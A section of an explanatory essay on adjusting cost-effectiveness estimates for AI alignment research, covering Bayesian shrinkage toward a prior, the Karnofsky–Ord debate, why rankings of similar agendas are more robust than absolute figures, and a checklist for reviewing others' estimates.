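### Shrinking the estimate

The remedy is the adjustment from the Oxford Prioritisation Project's treatment of MIRI, which averages the estimate with a prior, meaning what the donor expected of such a project before doing the calculation. Written as a weight on the new estimate, the formula is

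**weight = 1 ÷ (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)**

and the prior gets the rest. In titotal's simulation, the true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. The well-evidenced charities had errors of 50 and got a weight of 0.8, and the speculative ones had errors of 200 and got 0.2. With this correction, the simulated donor chose a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time and was right in 75% of cases.

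When errors multiply, the formula applies to logarithms. Suppose the donor believes the median alignment agenda averts 1 basis point per $1 billion and nine in ten agendas are within a factor of 10 of that. The table treats the estimate of 9 as a median and shrinks it towards 1.

| Range of error, nine times in ten | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted median |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 81% | 6.0 |
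| Factor of 15 | 42% | 2.5 |
| Factor of 150 | 17% | 1.5 |
| Factor of 729 | 11% | 1.3 |

With independent errors, the average falls from 34 to about 4.5, so the correction also matters to a donor who maximises expected value. The prior matters as much as the errors. If the donor thought the median agenda averted only 0.1 basis points per $1 billion, the adjusted median would be about 0.7.

Holden Karnofsky argued for this kind of correction in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, but donors who rank projects by estimated value alone ignore how well supported each estimate is. Karnofsky also showed that a larger estimate can lead to a smaller adjusted value. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation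 of 1, and an estimate of *X* is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 when *X* is 1 but only about 0.01 when *X* is 100. Multiplying a rough estimate by 10% to be safe doesn't make this correction, because the percentage stays the same however large the estimate is.

Karnofsky thought that donors could seldom write down a reasonable prior, and that when the inputs are too rough, a stated intuition loses less information than a calculation. He therefore did not want donors to replace one formula with another.

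Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates, but replied that this is part of calculating expected value correctly and no reason to stop maximising it. He also rejected a bell-shaped prior for the most extreme cases. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, took the argument to be that expected value may be the right goal but a poor working method. Another commenter, Jonah S, answered that projects may differ in value by many orders of magnitude and that unaided intuition often misses such differences. He found it implausible that intuition alone would reduce existential risk better than intuition combined with careful calculation.

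A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* makes the related objection that shrinking estimates changes little if a few projects are far better than all the others, because ordinary errors are too small to hide the gap. This is a good objection when errors are small, but it is much weaker for alignment research, where the errors may also span several orders of magnitude.

The donor has no record of completed alignment agendas to take a prior from. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) describes hierarchical Bayesian models, which analyse a set of options together and estimate how much they vary. These models need some independent information about the size of the errors, because a wide spread of estimates could come from real differences or from bad guesses. A donor could also correct for the same problem twice. GiveWell already multiplies the measured effect of deworming by 0.13 because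 the evidence rests mainly on one experiment, and titotal thinks a further correction for the optimizer's curse would be a mistake. A donor who has deliberately chosen cautious inputs should shrink the result less.

Karnofsky put more trust in conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. Many published estimates of how much alignment research lowers the probability of catastrophe use inputs or structure from other estimates, so together they provide less independent support than their number suggests.

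### Rankings can be firmer than absolute figures

Suppose the donor has a second $50 million agenda with the same addressable risk, timing, share of risk removed and chance that nobody else would have found the result. Its chance of success is 10% instead of 5%, and its adoption probability is 75% instead of 50%. It averts 27 basis points per $1 billion, three times as much as the first. The four shared inputs cancel when the donor divides one estimate by the other:

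**ratio = (10% × 75%) ÷ (5% × 50%) = 3**

If the addressable risk is 0.06% instead of 10%, the two estimates fall to 0.16 and 0.05, but the second agenda is still three times as good. A sceptic and a worried researcher can therefore prefer the same agenda even if they disagree about whether either deserves money.

Only four uncertain numbers remain in the ratio, the probabilities of success and adoption for each agenda. If each could independently be off by a factor of 3, the ratio could be off by a factor of 3^√4, or 9. Treating all twelve inputs as independent would wrongly make this 45. The chance that the second agenda is better is about 79% with four independent inputs and 68% with twelve. It rises to 88% if the errors in the two success probabilities have a correlation of 0.5 and the errors in the two adoption probabilities do too, as they might if the same person made the guesses for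 both agendas.

An input cancels only if it is the same for both agendas in every scenario. If one agenda works when alignment is moderately hard and the other works when it is very hard, the addressable risk differs between those cases and doesn't cancel. Timing doesn't cancel between a one-year project and a ten-year one, and almost nothing cancels between alignment research and biosecurity. The donor's ranking of similar agendas is therefore the most robust result. The claim that 9 basis points per $1 billion beats another cause holds only if all six inputs are roughly right.

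### A checklist for somebody else's estimate

1. Find out whether the outcome is extinction or any existential catastrophe, and whether the reduction is absolute or relative.
2. Check whose starting risk the estimate uses and whether it already allows for other people's safety research.
3. Look for the deduction for risks that alignment research cannot reach. It should appear once.
4. Look for success, timing, adoption and what others would have done anyway. A single assumed total may cover all four, but its author should be able to say so.
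5. Ask whether the result is an average over the field or the effect of the next person or dollar.
6. Check that the cost covers everything needed to get the benefit, including later spending by other people.
7. See whether the estimate allows the research to do harm.
8. If it relies on conditional forecasts, ask whether they measure the effect of a milestone or only what the milestone would reveal.
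9. Find out whether the inputs are averages or medians, and recalculate with several of them wrong in the same direction.
10. Identify the one input that would most easily reverse the decision, and look for evidence about that input first.
11. Ask how many projects the author compared before this one came top, and whether anyone has shrunk the estimate since.
12. If the estimate supports a ranking, cross out the inputs that both options share and judge the ones that are left.
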